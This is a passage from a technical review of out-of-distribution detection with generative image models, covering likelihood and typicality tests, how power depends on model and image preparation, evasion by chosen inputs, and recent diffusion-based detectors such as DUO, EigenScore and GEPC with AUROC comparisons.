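$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{r(x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Typicality corrects only for the entropy of the clean data, which is why it can miss OOD sources with ordinary likelihoods.

The decomposition is an identity, so it holds whether or not the model is right, and it can't show which of the other two explanations is correct. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if the supports were disjoint and the model perfect, the divergence would be infinite and images of house numbers would have a likelihood of zero. Actual models give these images high likelihoods, so a poor fit may be part of the problem. Measuring the share due to entropy would require estimating the entropy of photographs, which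 nobody knows how to do reliably.

Kim and Yoon give newer evidence for the role of entropy. They added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and left the clean images unchanged. For Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the likelihood's AUROC approached 1 when the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. Noise raises entropy, as the explanation requires, but it can also move the images further from the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the entropy term.

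They turn the idea into a detector that adds more noise to images that are less similar to the clean data, as measured by a pretrained network. The detector worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. They conclude that likelihood follows entropy more than content. But in that version, the amount of noise is the flow's only information about the image, so the pretrained network does the detecting.

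### Power can change while the false positive rate stays fixed

A better fit to clean data does not guarantee more power. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example with clean data from N(0, 1) and OOD data from N(2, 1). The correct model has mean 0, and ranking inputs by low density gives an AUROC of 0.855. If the model's mean is instead far below zero, the fit is very poor but the AUROC rises to 0.921, because the inputs with the lowest density are then the largest ones. Li and colleagues also compared flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, and those with higher likelihoods on clean images did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 better.

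A test's power can differ between models that fit equally well. Bergamin and colleagues compared two Glow checkpoints, and the score test's AUROC against SVHN was 0.794 at one and 0.689 at the other, while typicality's hardly changed, at 0.865 and 0.853. When they trained five hierarchical VAEs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the AUROC against SVHN was 0.026 for the score test and 0.003 for typicality. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, however, it was 0.008 for the score test and 0.025 for typicality. So neither statistic is always more stable, and an operator without OOD data can't tell which checkpoint to keep.

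How the OOD images are prepared matters even more, as the combined test's results on resized CelebA photographs showed. The table gives AUROCs for single statistics from the same experiments by Bergamin and colleagues, with Lanczos as a third interpolation method.

| Model and statistic | Bilinear | Lanczos | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow (RMSProp), typicality | 0.393 | 0.622 | 0.888 |
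| Glow (RMSProp), score | 0.656 | 0.787 | 0.929 |
| PixelCNN++ (trained by the team), typicality | 0.558 | 0.740 | 0.890 |
| PixelCNN++ (trained by the team), score | 0.700 | 0.671 | 0.832 |
| PixelCNN++ (trained by the team), gradient norm | 0.586 | 0.504 | 0.420 |

Every column uses the same faces. As the images get sharper, typicality with Glow improves from worse than chance to fairly good, while the gradient norm with PixelCNN++ gets worse. The false positive rate is the same throughout because calibration uses only CIFAR-10 images. A power estimate applies only to the model, OOD source and image preparation used to measure it.

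### Inputs chosen to pass the test

A power estimate is also an average over inputs chosen without regard to the test, so it does not apply when someone uses the test statistic to choose the input. Suppose a test flags 95% of images of house numbers. Someone who can compute its p-values draws 100 of these images at random and submits the one with the largest p-value. That image passes if any of the 100 would, which has probability 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

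They can also alter an image instead of searching for one. A test on a single statistic places only one condition on 3,072 pixel values, so there are many ways to change the statistic while keeping the content. For example, doubling the contrast of house numbers defeated the typicality test. Combining tests adds conditions and may make the search harder, but the earlier proof still applies.

A useful estimate of a test's power against someone trying to evade it would have to come from people who know the test and try to get past it, and it would hold only against the methods they tried. More OOD benchmarks would not provide this estimate, because an evader can adapt to any test developed with them.

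### Difference in distribution and difference in meaning

Li and colleagues mainly object to detectors built on classifiers, because these measure whether an input has unusual features or an uncertain label, not whether it comes from another source. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks need not learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. When they tested such a classifier on dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.537. That score is equivalent to a score test on a Gaussian model of the features, so the objection applies to parametric tests whenever the features come from a classifier.

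They also measured how well the features could separate clean from OOD data at best. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier directly to clean and OOD features, which a real detector can't do. Even this could not fully separate the two on difficult OOD collections. They call the remaining error irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers, and a nonlinear one might do better. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of OOD data to expect.

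Li and colleagues correctly point out that a generative model's density p(x) is not the probability that x is OOD, which also depends on the density of OOD inputs and how common they are. A p-value isn't meant to be that probability either. It describes only clean inputs, so it can be valid without any knowledge of OOD inputs, but the operator may want to know the probability that x is OOD instead.

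An operator often cares whether the meaning of the images has changed. Li and colleagues distinguish semantic shifts, which introduce new classes, from covariate shifts, such as noise or a scanner in another hospital, which leave the correct label unchanged. With a covariate shift, the operator may want a classifier that copes with the change rather than an alarm. A distribution test is correct to flag images from the new scanner, because they come from a different source, but it may miss new classes photographed in much the same style as the clean data, as the combined test mostly did with CIFAR-100.

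Adding an "anything else" class to a classifier helps only if that class's training examples resemble the outliers that later arrive. Li and colleagues trained such a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outside class. It recognized bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice. This is the problem of specifying an alternative hypothesis, and defining outliers by meaning instead of distribution doesn't avoid it.

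### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Most recent detectors use diffusion models but not their likelihoods. A common approach adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it and measures the reconstruction error. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that this score can fail for much the same reason as the likelihood. With an ideal denoiser, the average error on OOD images minus the average error on in-distribution images is the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between the distributions and is never negative. The second measures how much harder OOD images are to denoise, so it is negative when they are easier. If it is negative enough to outweigh the first, OOD images have smaller errors on average.

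*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the denoising error must be larger on average for OOD inputs, but this doesn't follow from its inequality, which compares two denoisers on the same images rather than one denoiser on in-distribution and OOD images. The paper's detector still works fairly well. It estimates how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one, and adds up the uncertainty in the few directions where it is largest.

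DUO combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's intermediate features respond to small changes in the noisy image. *GEPC*, by Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), tests symmetry by flipping, rotating or shifting a noisy image, applying the model, reversing the transformation and comparing the result with the output for the untransformed image. Javid and colleagues compared these detectors with older statistics on 12 pairs of image collections. The table gives AUROCs for four of the pairs, with the training collection first, and the average over all 12.

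| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CelebA | CelebA, SVHN | All 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.484 | 0.753 | 0.584 |
| Typicality | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.773 | 0.701 |
| GEPC | 0.750 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.953 | 0.784 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.427 | 0.888 | 0.838 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.544 | 1.000 | 0.897 |

Detection has improved considerably since the 2022 tests, especially on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. DUO is also much faster than EigenScore, taking 0.28 seconds per image rather than 9.48. But DUO is close to chance on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where an older diffusion method, DiffPath, reached an AUROC of 0.887. The noise-space test is most comparable on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where it had an AUROC of 0.946, though with a different model. Pairs that include CelebA are less comparable because of the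 resizing problem.

DUO needs no OOD data, but it still relies on an assumption about the alternative. It measures the layer that best distinguishes clean images from rotated and flipped copies. These copies stand in for real OOD images, so the choice of layer is good only if real OOD images affect the same layer.

Another approach is to model the likelihood of image features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on the feature vectors that a pretrained network computes from images. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels again assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but one trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier ranked the two correctly.

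Performance depends heavily on the choice of pretrained network. With ImageNet as the clean data, Ding and colleagues report an average AUROC over four OOD collections of 0.932 with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a very large image collection, and 0.638 with features from MAE, another self-supervised network. The distance to the nearest clean feature vectors did about as well as the likelihood with DINOv2 (0.931) and slightly better with MAE (0.666), so most of the improvement comes from the features. They make the test more sensitive to differences in meaning, but it can't detect any difference that the network discards.

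These four detectors output scores, not p-values. EigenScore adds standardized values, DUO takes a weighted sum of two, and Ding and colleagues compare a likelihood with a threshold. Rouzoumka and colleagues say GEPC is not a conformal method but could be made into one. They contrast it with iDECODe, a 2022 detector that builds a conformal test from similar violations of symmetry. The noise-space test already includes a calibrated threshold.

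Ranking each image's score against the scores of held-out clean images would give the other methods valid p-values too. DUO already uses its calibration set to choose the layer, noise levels and weights, so an operator would need a separate set for the ranking.
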